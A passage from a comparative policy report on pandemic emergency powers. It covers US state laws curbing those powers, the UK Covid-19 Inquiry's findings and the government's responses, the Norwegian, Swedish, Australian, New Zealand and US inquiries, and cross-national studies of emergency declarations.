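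Mello, Jiang and colleagues at Temple University then examined the laws that would outlast COVID-19. They found that 24 states had adopted 65 such laws between January 2021 and April 2023. Stanford Health Policy's *States Adopt Dangerous Legal Reforms Undercutting Public Health Emergency Powers* (2024) summarizes the results. Eleven states limited officials' power to restrict religious gatherings, and seven limited their power to close businesses. Five prohibited mask mandates, and four adopted new bans on requiring vaccines or proof of vaccination. Others shortened the time that a governor's emergency could last without a vote, or barred local governments from adopting stricter rules than the state's. In three states, officials will not enforce federal orders they believe are unconstitutional, regardless of how courts have ruled.

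The laws described as limits did very different things. North Dakota added a check on health officers by requiring elected officials to approve their emergency actions, and it also removed the state health officer's power to require masks. Kansas made it harder to close businesses and let counties choose weaker rules than the governor's. But *Notable Changes to State Emergency Governance in 2021*, a scorecard from the Maine Policy Institute, which favours limits, marked Kansas down because its new law allowed repeated 30-day extensions of an emergency. The old law had allowed a single extension.

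Mello and her colleagues concluded that many of the reforms made the law worse. They also found older weaknesses that the legislatures had not fixed. No law required federal or state officials to act against a health threat, so a governor could do nothing or lift restrictions too soon. State statutes were written for short, local emergencies such as a bioterrorist attack, and most did not clearly allow officials to restrict large groups for long periods. The new laws mostly removed powers and did not require officials to use those that remained. The researchers welcomed some procedural changes, such as requiring officials to explain their orders.

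Their finding is a legal judgement about the texts. No comparable pandemic has yet tested the new laws, so nobody can say how many deaths they might cause. A policy brief from LawAtlas (2022), which supports strong emergency powers, conceded that it was too early to draw firm conclusions about how best to divide those powers among the branches of government.

### The case for limits

*Checks, Balances, and Emergencies* argues the other side. The Regulatory Transparency Project of the Federalist Society, a network of conservative and libertarian lawyers, published it, and its eight authors include Shoshana Weissmann of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets and limited government.

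Boucek and colleagues argued that an emergency is a situation the legislature cannot deal with in time, not one it is unwilling to deal with. Few statutes make this distinction. Texas and New York define a disaster as the occurrence or threat of widespread or severe damage, injury or loss from any natural or man-made cause, which could describe almost any social problem. Two weeks after ending New York's COVID-19 emergency in 2021, Governor Andrew Cuomo declared one over gun violence and directed more than $138 million to programmes against it. Boucek and colleagues did not dispute that the money might be well spent, but objected that the legislature should have decided. They considered time limits the most effective control because these force a governor to win a vote.

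In a debate transcribed in the Regulatory Transparency Project's *Emergency Management Statutes* (2022), Luke Wake, one of the eight, described representing an indoor mini-golf business in Fresno, California, that state orders had closed for more than a year while other places of entertainment could open. He thought a state could at least give 30 days' notice of a rule made six months into an emergency. His opponent, David Carrillo of the University of California, Berkeley, replied that most complaints of abuse were disagreements about policy. Real abuse, he said, would be something like a governor confiscating guns on the pretext that the virus spread at shooting ranges, and he had seen very little like that. He agreed that emergencies need time limits, but thought their end was much harder to identify than their beginning.

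Wake's argument is convincing for the later months of the pandemic, when legislatures could meet. It supports deadlines, notice and votes, but not laws that ban mask mandates or business closures in every future epidemic, since those bind future officials before anyone knows what the disease is. Time limits also have a weakness, which Boucek and colleagues mention. Some state legislatures sit for only a few months a year, or every second year, so states that set deadlines there also need a rule for recalling members quickly.

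The two sides agree more than their titles suggest. Mello and her coauthors wanted more procedural checks, provided that officials kept the essential tools. The Commonwealth Fund's *Modernizing Public Health Emergency Powers Laws Again* accepted that the balance states struck after the September 2001 attacks did not suit a long pandemic and was unacceptable to many Americans. It proposed letting legislatures modify a governor's measures without ending the whole emergency, which would address one of the main complaints of Boucek and colleagues.

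### How the federal emergencies ended

Health secretaries had renewed the public health emergency ten times by September 2022, when Biden said the pandemic was over. *Out Like a Lion* reports that his remark brought immediate calls to end the federal and state declarations. His administration renewed the emergency again the next month. By then much ordinary health care depended on the declarations, as Hungarian regulation depended on the state of danger. Hospitals were working under waivers, and states were receiving extra money on condition that they kept people on Medicaid. In December 2022 Congress gave the Medicaid condition its own end date, so that the end of the emergency would not cause millions of people to lose their cover.

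In January 2023 the Biden administration announced that it would end the national and public health emergencies on 11 May, and said that ending them abruptly would cause chaos in the health system. Congress passed a one-sentence joint resolution to end the national emergency sooner, with 68 votes in the Senate, and Biden signed it on 10 April although his administration had opposed it. The public health emergency expired as planned on 11 May, and the Title 42 expulsions ended with it because the CDC's order depended on the declaration.

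A week later the Supreme Court disposed of the pending Title 42 case. In a statement that Beaufort County Now reprinted, Gorsuch wrote that since March 2020 Americans might have experienced the greatest peacetime intrusions on civil liberties in the country's history. He criticized governors, federal agencies and his own Court, and faulted legislatures for staying silent. He thought the Court had been wrong to let the states prolong an emergency decree made for one crisis in order to deal with another.

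## What the COVID-19 inquiries found and changed

By the time the last American COVID-19 emergency ended in May 2023, several other countries had asked independent bodies to examine their governments' handling of the pandemic. Their reports are the main evidence on the test of learning, which is whether a review changed anything. Some were statutory inquiries, official investigations with legal power to compel evidence, while others had to rely on cooperation.

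| Country | Who investigated | Set up | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Commission appointed by the government | April 2020 | April 2021 and April 2022 |
| Sweden | Commission appointed by the government | June 2020 | December 2020, October 2021 and February 2022 |
| United Kingdom | Statutory inquiry, able to compel evidence | June 2022 | Seven between July 2024 and November 2026, with three to come |
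| New Zealand | Royal commission, able to compel evidence | December 2022 | November 2024, then a second phase with a deadline of February 2026 |
| United States | Subcommittee of the House of Representatives, able to compel evidence | January 2023 | December 2024 |
| Australia | Three-member panel, unable to compel evidence | September 2023 | October 2024 |

Boris Johnson's government set up the UK Covid-19 Inquiry under the Inquiries Act 2005 and appointed Baroness Heather Hallett, a former Court of Appeal judge, to chair it. She can order people to testify and hand over documents. In 2023 the Cabinet Office challenged her demand for Johnson's unredacted WhatsApp messages in the High Court and lost. But she cannot find anyone liable in civil or criminal law, and governments are free to ignore her recommendations, as the law firm Harper Macleod notes.

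The Inquiry had cost £204 million by March 2026 and was the most expensive inquiry in history, according to The Irish Times' *UK’s NHS ‘teetered on brink of collapse’ during Covid pandemic, inquiry finds* (2026). None of the other bodies in the table cost nearly as much. Hallett divided the work into ten investigations, or modules, covering the governments of all four UK nations. For the module on health care, she heard 93 witnesses over ten weeks and gathered 300,000 pages of evidence.

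### Planning for the wrong pandemic

Hallett published her first report, on preparedness, on 18 July 2024. Its central finding was that Britain had planned only for influenza. *The Covid Inquiry has published its first in a series of reports* (2024), a summary by barristers at Serjeants' Inn, describes Britain as having "prepared for the wrong pandemic".

Planners expected an influenza virus to spread too fast to contain, so they thought hard about staff shortages and excess deaths and much less about tracing contacts or isolating infected people. This mistaken focus on influenza also helps explain why the Coronavirus Act, which grew out of a draft influenza bill, contained no power to lock down England.

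Hallett made ten recommendations, including a much simpler system for preparing for emergencies, a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, and an independent statutory body responsible for preparedness (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2024). She gave the four governments six months to reply.

The government ran the exercise, named Pegasus, in September and October 2025 and describes it as the largest national pandemic exercise ever. In March 2026 it published a new pandemic strategy, but a list of improvements that ministers published that month does not include the independent body. It is not surprising that ministers moved faster on the exercise, since it tested officials for only a few weeks and a statutory body could go on criticizing them for years.

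### "Too little, too late"

The second report, on political decisions, followed on 20 November 2025. In her statement on publication, *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*, Hallett described the response of all four governments as "too little, too late". She called February 2020 a lost month, a judgement the Independent Panel had made in 2021 about governments worldwide. Ministers knew that up to 80 per cent of the population would catch the virus in the reasonable worst case, and that the test and trace system could not cope. They still did not act with urgency, partly because they believed assurances that the country was well prepared.

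Hallett thinks governments should avoid lockdowns if they possibly can, by acting early. She found that if the government had issued its advice of 16 March 2020 against unnecessary contact sooner, the compulsory lockdown might have been shorter, or conceivably unnecessary. By 23 March, ministers' own inaction had left them no real choice but to impose one.

She was harsher about the autumn, calling it inexcusable that the governments repeated the same mistakes when scientists had predicted a second wave and there were better data and more tests than in the spring. A short lockdown in England in late September might have made the one that began on 5 November shorter and less severe. Scotland quickly imposed strict local measures and avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn.

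Northern Ireland's failure was partly procedural. Its ministers share power across the nationalist and unionist communities, and certain votes pass only with enough support from both. Parties designed this rule for communal disputes, but in November 2020 Democratic Unionist Party ministers used it to block an extension of the COVID-19 restrictions, against medical advice. After four days of meetings, the Executive extended the restrictions by one week. They then lapsed for a week before ministers reimposed them for two. Cases rose by 25 per cent during the lapse, although a correlation over one week is weak evidence that the lapse caused the rise.

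Hallett also considered the effects of rule-breaking by the people who made the rules. Police issued 126 penalty notices over social events in Downing Street, including one to Johnson. Researchers at University College London, who surveyed the public throughout the pandemic, found that confidence in the government fell clearly in England in the days after newspapers reported that Dominic Cummings, Johnson's chief adviser, had travelled across the country during lockdown. There was no similar fall in Wales or Scotland, which makes it more likely that the scandal was the cause.

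### The estimate of 23,000 deaths

Coverage of the report focused mainly on a statement in its executive summary that a mandatory lockdown on or just after 16 March, a week earlier than the actual one, would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48 per cent, or about 23,000.

The figure came from a model that Edward Knock, Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London had published in 2021. They simulated how the virus spread in care homes and the wider community, and adjusted the simulation to match regional records of tests, hospital admissions and deaths. Then they reran it with transmission starting to fall a week earlier. Because infections were growing exponentially, this cut deaths in the model from 48,600 to about 25,600, with a plausible range of 15,900 to 38,400 for the lower figure. The earlier start could therefore have saved between about 10,000 and almost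 33,000 lives, and that range allows only for the uncertainty within the model.

After a complaint, the Office for Statistics Regulation examined the wording. In *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, its head, Ed Humpherson, objected that the summary treated a model as proof by claiming that the model had "established" the reduction. In response to a question from Humpherson, Ferguson confirmed that his team had simulated both the voluntary measures of 16 March and the compulsory lockdown starting a week earlier, whereas the summary had attributed the whole effect to the lockdown.

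In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah, the Inquiry's secretary, accepted that "established" was too definitive and promised stronger checks on statistics in future summaries. He noted that the main report had used more careful language, and that the published paper had not made the voluntary measures clear. But he argued that Hallett's conclusion about timing rested on all the evidence she had heard, so correcting one sentence did not change it.

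Other critics went further. GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* reported that two Oxford academics, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, had challenged the figure. Simon Wood, a statistician at the University of Edinburgh, had already published a more technical objection. He worked backwards from dates of death and concluded that infections were probably falling before the lockdown began on 23 March. If he is right, voluntary measures accounted for much of the fall, and compulsion added less than the Imperial team believed.

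This dispute matters more for emergency law than for the verdict on ministers. Hallett's main finding holds even if Wood is right, because bringing the voluntary measures forward would still have prevented many deaths. But Wood's argument weakens any claim that the delay in imposing legal restrictions caused 23,000 deaths. The government could have given the advice of 16 March a week earlier without any new power.

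### Emergency law in Hallett's report

Ministers said publicly that the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 was legally unsuitable because the epidemic was not sudden enough. Documents that earlier reviewers did not have, quoted in Hallett (2025), *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, show that appearances also mattered. A briefing prepared for Johnson before a meeting on 2 March 2020 warned that using the Act "would undoubtedly signal lack of grip". Officials also thought people might see it as an overreaction or as a failure to prepare. The same briefing recorded that the Leader of the Commons, Jacob Rees-Mogg, would have preferred the 2004 Act.

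Matt Hancock, then health secretary, told the Inquiry that the Civil Contingencies Act was legally unsuitable because it covered only "unforeseen" events and could be used for only 30 days, too short for a lockdown. Neither reason is quite right. The Act requires an urgent need, but the event can be foreseen, and ministers can make new regulations when the old ones lapse after 30 days.

Hallett declined to rule on whether the 2004 Act would have been better. Johnson testified that there were considerable advantages in treating the country as a single unit, and the former Welsh secretary, Simon Hart, said the choice of statute was what he would most like to change. Mark Drakeford and Nicola Sturgeon, who led the Welsh and Scottish governments, replied that the virus spread unevenly and that devolved ministers knew their own health services and answered to their own voters. Both sides had a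 point, but their argument was about which government should hold the power and did little to settle how much control legislatures should have.

Her evidence on that question was clearer. She accepted that ministers had needed to move quickly at first, then listed cases in which they could have asked Parliament beforehand. In England they used the urgent procedure to impose the legal duty to self-isolate in September 2020, after months of public discussion. The Scottish government had used the equivalent procedure once or twice a year before the pandemic, but used it more than 120 times between March 2020 and February 2022. A committee of the Scottish Parliament found its use unjustified in five cases, including the vaccine certification scheme. Ministers in Northern Ireland made 83 sets of rules without the Assembly's prior approval. Members of the Welsh Parliament complained that they were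 debating rules that had taken effect weeks earlier.

The Conservative government in London, the Scottish National Party government in Edinburgh, the Labour government in Cardiff and the five-party coalition in Belfast all relied on the fast procedure well after the first weeks. That suggests the procedure was more at fault than any one set of ministers, because it let any government decide for itself that a matter was urgent.

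Hallett recommended that legislatures normally approve wide-ranging public health powers before they take effect. Ministers who used the urgent procedure would have to meet clear criteria and report to the legislature every two months, and their regulations would typically expire within two months. She also asked for a review of whether ministers could use the 2004 Act as a stopgap while Parliament passed a law specific to the emergency. The House of Lords Constitution Committee had proposed much the same in 2021.

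### The reports of 2026

The Inquiry published five more reports in 2026. The March report on health care concluded that hospitals had "coped, but only just". They had entered the pandemic with too few beds and too many unfilled jobs. Hallett found that early guidance on infection control was based on the false assumption that the virus spread by contact and not through the air. The slogan "stay home, protect the NHS, save lives" may also have deterred people with heart attacks from going to hospital, though she credited the instruction to stay at home with securing compliance with the first lockdown.

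The UK Covid-19 Inquiry then published reports on vaccines and treatments in April and on procurement in July (*Inquiry Module Reports*). It published its report on social care on 20 October and its report on testing, tracing and isolation on 19 November (Cabinet Office, *UK Covid-19 Inquiry*, 2026). The last report, on the pandemic's effects on society, is due in the summer of 2027.

### What the British government accepted

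The UK Government (2026) replied to the report on decision-making on 25 March 2026. Ministers said they broadly agreed with Hallett's 19 recommendations, but what they were willing to do varied widely from one recommendation to another. The table includes one recommendation from her first report, the exercise.

| Recommendation | Government's position |
|---|---|
| Hold a pandemic exercise at least every three years | First one held in autumn 2025 |
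| Invite the devolved governments to the main scientific advisory group from the start | Done, normally as observers |
| Design a central taskforce and committees for a long emergency | Written into the crisis manual and the draft pandemic plan |
| Arrange cover for a prime minister who cannot work | Accepted, with arrangements to follow |
| Bring into force a duty on public bodies to consider social and economic inequality | Drafting guidance |
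| Review the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | Promised by March 2027 |
| Publish scientific advice routinely | Partly accepted, subject to the judgement of the government of the day |
| Require prior approval of wide-ranging powers, with expiry dates and regular reports | Left to the government of the day |
| Require by law an assessment of how decisions affect children's rights | Declined |

The government carried out the recommendations that reorganised its own offices but mostly resisted those that would have limited its discretion. The inequality duty is an exception, though Labour had already promised it in its election manifesto.

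Ministers refused to make assessments of children's rights compulsory because they feared these would become a mechanical exercise, and Hallett had herself acknowledged that decision-makers in a crisis might feel they had no time for them. Their argument on parliamentary approval is much weaker. They said that each emergency needs its own legislative approach, so the government of the time should choose the procedure. Hallett's proposal already allowed for that. It covered only public health law and permitted exceptions under stated criteria, so ministers were refusing the obligation to justify an exception.

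The promised review of the 2004 Act may also cover less than Hallett asked for. Every five years, ministers must by law review the planning regulations made under the Act, and they intend to use the next review to look at the Act as a whole. Those regulations concern the duties of councils and emergency services, but Hallett's questions were about the emergency powers and whether the conditions for using them suit a slow-moving crisis.

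The government publishes its progress on an online dashboard, which the Cabinet Office updated in November 2026. The Inquiry also monitors its own recommendations, but only until it closes. In 2024 a House of Lords committee suggested that a permanent parliamentary committee follow up the recommendations of every public inquiry, which would allow monitoring to continue after 2027.

### Who took the decisions in Norway and Sweden

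Norway's commission reported first on the legal basis of the lockdown, the question that took Britain longest to examine. The government appointed the commission, chaired by the physician Stener Kvinnsland, in April 2020 and received its first report a year later.

On 12 March 2020 Norway's Directorate of Health, an agency under the health ministry, closed schools and many businesses across the country. The infection control law allows the directorate to impose such measures nationally when a serious outbreak makes quick action essential. Norway's coronavirus commission thought the lockdown was the right decision but that the King in Council, the formal meeting of the government, should have made it. The constitution reserves important matters for the King in Council, and few peacetime decisions had been more important. The commission also found that the authorities had not properly checked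 whether the measures were compatible with the constitution and human rights.

The government had already replaced the directorate's order with regulations adopted in council on 27 March 2020, two weeks after the lockdown began. The commission's finding therefore corrected nothing at the time, but it made clear to the next government who must sign such measures. The commission also found that the authorities had known a pandemic was the most likely national crisis and had still not prepared for one.

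Sweden's government left most of the early response to the Public Health Agency, which relied on advice. In June 2020 the government appointed a commission led by Mats Melin, a former president of the Supreme Administrative Court. The commission called the response slow and found the first measures insufficient to stop the virus or even to limit its spread very much. It also found the law on communicable diseases inadequate for a serious epidemic. That law dealt mainly with individual patients, so ministers had to limit crowds under public order legislation, which did not cover shops, gyms or private parties.

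Parliament passed a temporary pandemic law that took effect in January 2021, nine months before the commission published its criticism of the older law. The temporary law lapsed at the end of March 2022, five weeks after the commission's final report.

In that final report, Melin and his colleagues judged Sweden's reliance on voluntary measures fundamentally correct, and noted that excess mortality over the first two years was low by European standards. But they thought the government should have taken stricter steps in February and March 2020, such as a quarantine for people returning from skiing holidays in the Alps and a temporary closure of indoor venues. They also thought ministers should have led the response themselves instead of waiting for the agency. Ministers had left the agency to decide how much to do with powers that were too weak, a different problem from Norway's, where an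 agency had used a power that belonged to ministers.

Britain had a milder form of this problem. Ministers made the decisions but said they were "following the science", which Hallett found gave the false impression that scientists were in charge. Some scientists received threats as a result.

### Australia and New Zealand

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, chose a quick panel over a royal commission. Its members were the former senior official Robyn Kruk, the epidemiologist Catherine Bennett and the economist Angela Jackson. They could not compel anyone to give evidence, and their terms of reference excluded decisions that the states and territories had made on their own. This omission was serious because the states had ordered the lockdowns and closed the schools.

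The panel reported in October 2024, 13 months after Albanese announced it. It found that trust in government had fallen so far that the public would be unlikely to accept many of the same measures again. Emergency law depends on people obeying it, so a second lockdown under the same statute might work less well than the first.

Australia's inquiry panel recommended a permanent national centre for disease control, and the government committed A$251.7 million to it on the day the report came out. The Australian Centre for Disease Control opened as an independent statutory agency on 1 January 2026. It is the most concrete institution to follow any of these inquiries, but Labor had already promised it in the 2022 election campaign, and an interim version had operated inside the health department since January 2024. The inquiry contributed evidence for the centre and made it easier for the government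 to justify politically.

Jacinda Ardern's Labour government set up New Zealand's Royal Commission in December 2022, under the epidemiologist Tony Blakely, to draw lessons for the next pandemic. The commission's first report, in November 2024, made 39 recommendations. It credited the strategy of eliminating the virus with saving lives, but found that the country had struggled to move on from it, that some vaccine mandates had been too broad or had lasted too long, and that the response had damaged social cohesion. The COVID-19 Public Health Response Act lapsed the same month, which left the Health Act of 1956 as a main source of power against the next disease.

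After the 2023 election, the new coalition wanted a tougher look at Labour's later decisions. It added a second phase to the inquiry, with new commissioners under the lawyer Grant Illingworth, to examine vaccine mandates, the long Auckland lockdown of 2021, and testing. Illingworth had the power to summon witnesses. In August 2025 Ardern and three of her former ministers declined to give evidence in public, having already answered questions in private, and the commissioners decided not to force them. The power was still useful because it probably made private cooperation more likely, but voters never saw their former leaders answer the questions.

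### The United States

Congress considered creating an independent commission on COVID-19, like the 9/11 Commission. Senators from both parties backed the idea, but Congress left it out of the pandemic law it passed in December 2022. Philip Zelikow, who had directed the 9/11 Commission's staff, led a private group of 34 experts that had begun preparing for a national inquiry. When none was set up, the group published its findings as a book.

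The remaining inquiry was run by a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, and its focus shifted when control of the House changed. Under the Democrats, until the end of 2022, it concentrated on political interference in health agencies during Trump's presidency. Under the Republicans, it turned to the origin of the virus, mandates and the conduct of health officials. Its final report, published in December 2024, was more than 500 pages long. The Republican majority concluded that the virus had most likely come from a laboratory in Wuhan and that lockdowns had done more harm than good. Democratic members rejected much of this and published their own account.

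The subcommittee used its power to demand documents and testimony, but its members did not have to agree with one another, and each side could write for its own supporters. This shows that legal powers alone do not make an inquiry useful. Meanwhile, state legislatures had been rewriting their emergency laws since 2021 without any shared account of what had gone wrong.

### Speed against depth

Parliamentary committees reached several of Hallett's conclusions long before she did. In June 2021 the Constitution Committee criticised the emergency rules, and in October two House of Commons committees jointly described the delay to the first lockdown as one of the most important public health failures in the country's history. Parliament had identified the main mistakes in about a year and a half, at a tiny fraction of the cost of Hallett's inquiry.

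Hallett's inquiry reported four years after the committees, but it could explain the reasons behind the decisions. The committees had to accept what ministers chose to tell them about the 2004 Act, whereas Hallett could read the advice ministers had received, including the line about "lack of grip". The reasons matter because reforming only the legal obstacles in the Act would not remove a prime minister's fear of looking as if he had lost control. The public hearings also let bereaved families hear ministers answer for themselves, which no committee report could do.

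Delay has drawbacks besides the expense. Johnson left office in 2022 and Hancock left Parliament in 2024, and a different party was in government by the time the report on their decisions appeared. The change of government made the criticism easy for ministers to accept, and their foreword refers freely to the failures "of the government at the time", but it did nothing to make them accept limits on themselves. Meanwhile, the powers that Hallett criticized remained on the statute book, and ministers could have used them in the same form against a new disease.

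Hallett explained in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *July newsletter* (2024) that she was reporting in stages so that the country could learn lessons as quickly as possible. This helped, but perhaps less than she had hoped. She heard the evidence on political decisions between October 2023 and May 2024 and published the report on them 18 months later.

Splitting the work between two reports, as Norway did, may be better. Its first report settled questions that needed documents and legal analysis, such as who had the authority to close the country, and left slower questions for the second. Such legal questions do not need an epidemiological model or hundreds of witnesses. A legislature could ask for a review of the legal powers within a year, as Canada's Emergencies Act required of the Rouleau commission, and give a longer inquiry time to examine deaths, schools and the economy.

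### Judging with hindsight

Ministers and officials object that inquiries judge their decisions with hindsight. In early March 2020 nobody had reliable figures on how many people were infected or how many of them would die. Hallett accepted that she had to judge decisions in that context and acknowledged that there was often no good option. It is still unfair to judge a minister who had almost no data against a model run in 2021 with a full set.

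The hindsight objection is weaker where other governments had the same information and acted on it. South Korea knew no more about the virus than Britain did in February 2020, though it had experience of MERS. The objection is weaker still for the second wave, which British scientists had forecast. Findings on procedure hardly depend on hindsight. Norway's constitution was the same on 12 March 2020 as it was a year later, and British ministers knew in the summer of 2020 that they had been planning the rules on face coverings for weeks.

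Some critics accuse the Inquiry of bias rather than hindsight. In an open letter, which Collateral Global's *Analysis of UK Covid Inquiry* reproduces, British academics argued that the Inquiry had grown out of petitions from bereaved families and gave less of a hearing to people harmed by the restrictions. Hallett did record those harms, including lasting damage to children's education and to mental health. But in her report on decision-making she treats it as beyond doubt that the lockdowns saved lives, and the Imperial estimate concerns only their timing. There is no agreed method for the harder task of weighing the lives a lockdown saved against all its harms, and a judge who can summon witnesses is not much better placed to do it than anyone else.

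## What the pandemic cases have in common and where they differ

Each national inquiry judged one government, so none could separate its own country's faults from those that emergency law tends to have everywhere. The table shows how the WHO's alarm and the emergency laws of six countries did on the five tests. The Canadian row covers the Emergencies Act, which the government used against protesters, not the virus. The American row mainly covers federal powers.

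| | Speed | Fit | Control | Ending | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO | Good: power from 2007, used 30 January 2020 | Mixed: "pandemic" had no legal meaning until September 2025 | Poor: no court, and the Director-General overruled his committee in 2022 | Mixed: COVID-19 alarm ended in May 2023, polio's (2014) had not | Mixed: treaty amended in 2024, without penalties |
| Britain | Good: power from 2008, used 26 March 2020 | Good: lockdown upheld in December 2020 | Poor: first Commons vote after 39 days | Good: most temporary powers gone by the end of March 2022 | Mixed: exercise held in 2025, duty to seek prior votes refused in 2026 |
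| Hungary | Good: state of danger on 11 March 2020 | Poor: over 100 decrees with no discernible link to the emergency | Poor: governing parties held two-thirds of the seats until 2026 | Poor: ended on 13 May 2026 | Poor: triggers widened in 2022 |
| Spain | Good: law of 1981, used 14 March 2020 | Poor: home confinement annulled in July 2021 | Mixed: six votes for 15 days each, then one for six months | Good: ended on 9 May 2021 | Poor: still no epidemic law in June 2022 |
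| New Zealand | Good: Act of 1956, stay-home order on 3 April 2020 | Mixed: nine days without a legal order | Good from May 2020: a vote every 90 days | Mixed: two-year Act lasted until November 2024 | Mixed: 39 recommendations in 2024, but an Act of 1956 remains a main power |
| Canada | Good: Act of 1988, used 14 February 2022 | Poor: held unlawful in 2024 and 2026, appeal pending | Good: Commons vote after 7 days | Good: ended after 9 days | Mixed: compulsory inquiry reported in February 2023 |
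| United States | Good: health emergency on 31 January 2020 | Poor: Supreme Court blocked two measures, in 2021 and 2022 | Mixed: active courts, but thirteen renewals without a vote in Congress | Poor: ended on 11 May 2023 | Poor: no national commission, though 24 states passed 65 lasting laws |

Every case did well on speed, but none did well on all five tests. Some of the marks are debatable. Spain's mark for fit depends on a six-to-five judgment, and Canada's depends on rulings that the Supreme Court of Canada may reverse.

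English ministers won in court because their Act placed so few requirements on them. The Canadian government lost, even though Parliament voted quickly and the emergency ended after nine days, because its Act defined the emergencies it covered. A government's defeat in court can therefore be a sign that a statute had limits worth enforcing.

*Emergency Politics After Globalization* argues that international organizations rarely have rules that set out emergency powers in advance, and that the few that exist are poorly designed. The IHR are among those few, and WHO's row gives some support to the criticism of their design.

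### Whether the cases are typical

All six countries are wealthy by world standards, and none is in Africa, Asia or Latin America. Courts, commissions and campaign groups also documented their pandemic responses unusually well. Three sets of studies cover many more countries.

The V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg, which rates the quality of democracy around the world, tracked how governments treated democratic standards during the pandemic. Kolvani, Lundstedt and colleagues (2021), in *Pandemic Backsliding*, covered 144 countries with more than two million people each, from March 2020 to June 2021. They looked for seven kinds of violation:

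- discrimination
- breaches of rights that no emergency can suspend
- abusive enforcement
- measures without a time limit
- limits on the legislature
- official disinformation
- restrictions on the media

The index combines these violations into a score from 0 to 1. In their worst quarters, 13 governments committed no violations, 30 committed minor ones, 57 moderate ones and 44 major ones. Thirty-five of the governments with moderate or major violations were democracies. Media restrictions were the most common problem, with major limits in 98 countries. Thirty-nine countries placed moderate or major limits on their legislatures. The average score improved from 0.24 in the second quarter of 2020 to 0.18 a year later, and the number of governments committing major violations fell from 37 to 19.

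About 70 per cent of governments did something seriously wrong at some point. The New Statesman (2021) reported a similar figure from the intergovernmental body International IDEA, which found that 61 per cent of countries had imposed restrictions that were illegal, disproportionate, indefinite or unnecessary. The two figures are based on different criteria, so they are only roughly comparable.

V-Dem's index measures governments against standards drawn from human rights treaties, not whether they obeyed their own law. Kolvani and colleagues name New Zealand among the countries that maintained democratic standards, although its High Court found nine days of the lockdown unlawful. Under the treaties, a short and well-meant mistake about who must sign an order hardly matters.

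Ginsburg and Versteeg reached a more optimistic conclusion in *The Bound Executive*. They recorded the legal basis of the response in over a hundred countries, whether courts or legislatures reviewed it, and whether regional governments pushed back. They found that courts had insisted on proper procedure, weighed restrictions against the danger to health, and sometimes ordered governments to do more. *Emergency Powers During the Pandemic* (Arnhart, 2020) reports from their draft that at least ten governments, including those of China, Saudi Arabia and Tanzania, had acted with no clear legal basis, and that all ten were authoritarian.

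Their explanation is that a pandemic differs from a war or a terrorist attack. It moves slowly, information is scattered across the country, and local officials have to carry out the measures, so a national executive cannot easily act alone. This is persuasive, but they gathered their data in the first months of 2020, before most of the judgments in Spain, Canada and the United States and before Hungary's later states of danger. A legislature may also review a measure without being able to change it, as when the House of Commons voted on the English lockdown but could not amend it.

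The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt are more sceptical, and see the many lawsuits that governments lost as evidence of frequent overreach as well as of active courts. In *This time is different?* (2021), they counted 99 governments that had declared an emergency over COVID-19 by 10 May 2020, about half the world's total. They scored each constitution on how hard it makes declaring an emergency and how much extra power the executive gains by doing so, then compared 158 countries day by day. The amount of extra power strongly predicted a declaration, but the difficulty of declaring did not.

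They concluded that governments had behaved like "power-maximizers" and that the severity of the epidemic was irrelevant. Their results contradict the second claim, because a higher number of infections also made a declaration more likely. The first claim is plausible, but there is also a more innocent explanation for the governments' behavior. In an epidemic, a government has good reason to declare an emergency only if the constitution then gives it useful powers, such as the power to suspend freedom of movement. However, the index also counts powers to dissolve parliament and censor the media, which are no help against a virus.

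*Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) found that 115 of 853 emergency declarations violated the country's own constitution, and that autocracies were more likely to make such declarations. *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) found that during the pandemic, unconstitutional emergencies were instead substantially more likely in democracies. The risk was also higher where the rule of law was stronger and where the constitution's emergency provisions were more permissive.

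Spain, New Zealand and Canada all fit the surprising result for the rule of law. A likely reason is that countries with a strong rule of law have stricter rules and independent courts that can find when they have been broken. That does not explain the result for permissive provisions, since a looser constitution should be harder to violate. Perhaps governments with wide powers take less care to stay within them, as happened in Hungary.

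Breaking the constitution also does not necessarily damage democracy, because a country with good courts can break its rules in a panic and recover. *COVID-19 and democracy*, a literature review, cites research using V-Dem's data which found that countries with a stronger rule of law ran less risk of democratic decline.

### Early powers, late decisions

In all seven cases the main power existed before anyone needed it, but the people who held it were slow to use it. WHO waited a week, Britain and many others made too little use of February, and England and New Zealand announced lockdowns before signing the orders. *Executive Underreach, in Pandemics and Otherwise* (Pozen and Scheppele, 2020) describes national leaders who respond far too little to a real threat, whereas most writing on emergencies warns about rulers who do too much. Its main examples are Donald Trump and Jair Bolsonaro,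 then president of Brazil. It cites a model which estimated that the United States could have avoided 54 per cent of its reported deaths up to 3 May 2020 by acting a week earlier. That estimate is close to the disputed 48 per cent for England and needs the same caution.

Sweden is the counter-example, because its disease law was too weak for a serious epidemic. Grogan adds that the government could not legally oblige businesses to have their staff work from home. Better law would have given Swedish ministers more options in March 2020, but it is doubtful that they would have taken them, because they did not use the national powers they later acquired.

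### Strict laws and easier ones

British ministers chose a statute with fewer controls over the one written for national emergencies, and governments elsewhere made similar choices. Bjørnskov and Voigt report that Argentina's president issued some 50 emergency decrees without declaring a state of emergency, and that India imposed its lockdown by executive decree without involving parliament. Past abuses had made formal emergencies very unpopular in both countries. Among democracies, 79 per cent of those with weak decree powers declared an emergency, compared with 41 per cent of those that had strong decree powers and would have gained little from an emergency.

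Ní Aoláin sorts pandemic powers into four types: formal emergency powers, emergencies in fact but not in name, exceptional executive powers, and repurposed counter-terrorism or security powers. Counting only declared emergencies therefore misses much of what governments did.

But some governments did use the law meant for epidemics. Spain chose the regime that its 1981 law assigns to them, and New Zealand replaced its old power with an Act that gave the House more control, then relied on it. Using ordinary health law was not necessarily evasion, since in many countries it was the most suitable law available. The pattern is only that governments tended to avoid a strict statute when an easier one was available. The courts may have unintentionally strengthened that habit, because the Spanish and Canadian governments lost under their stricter laws and the British government won under its looser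 one.

### Expiry dates

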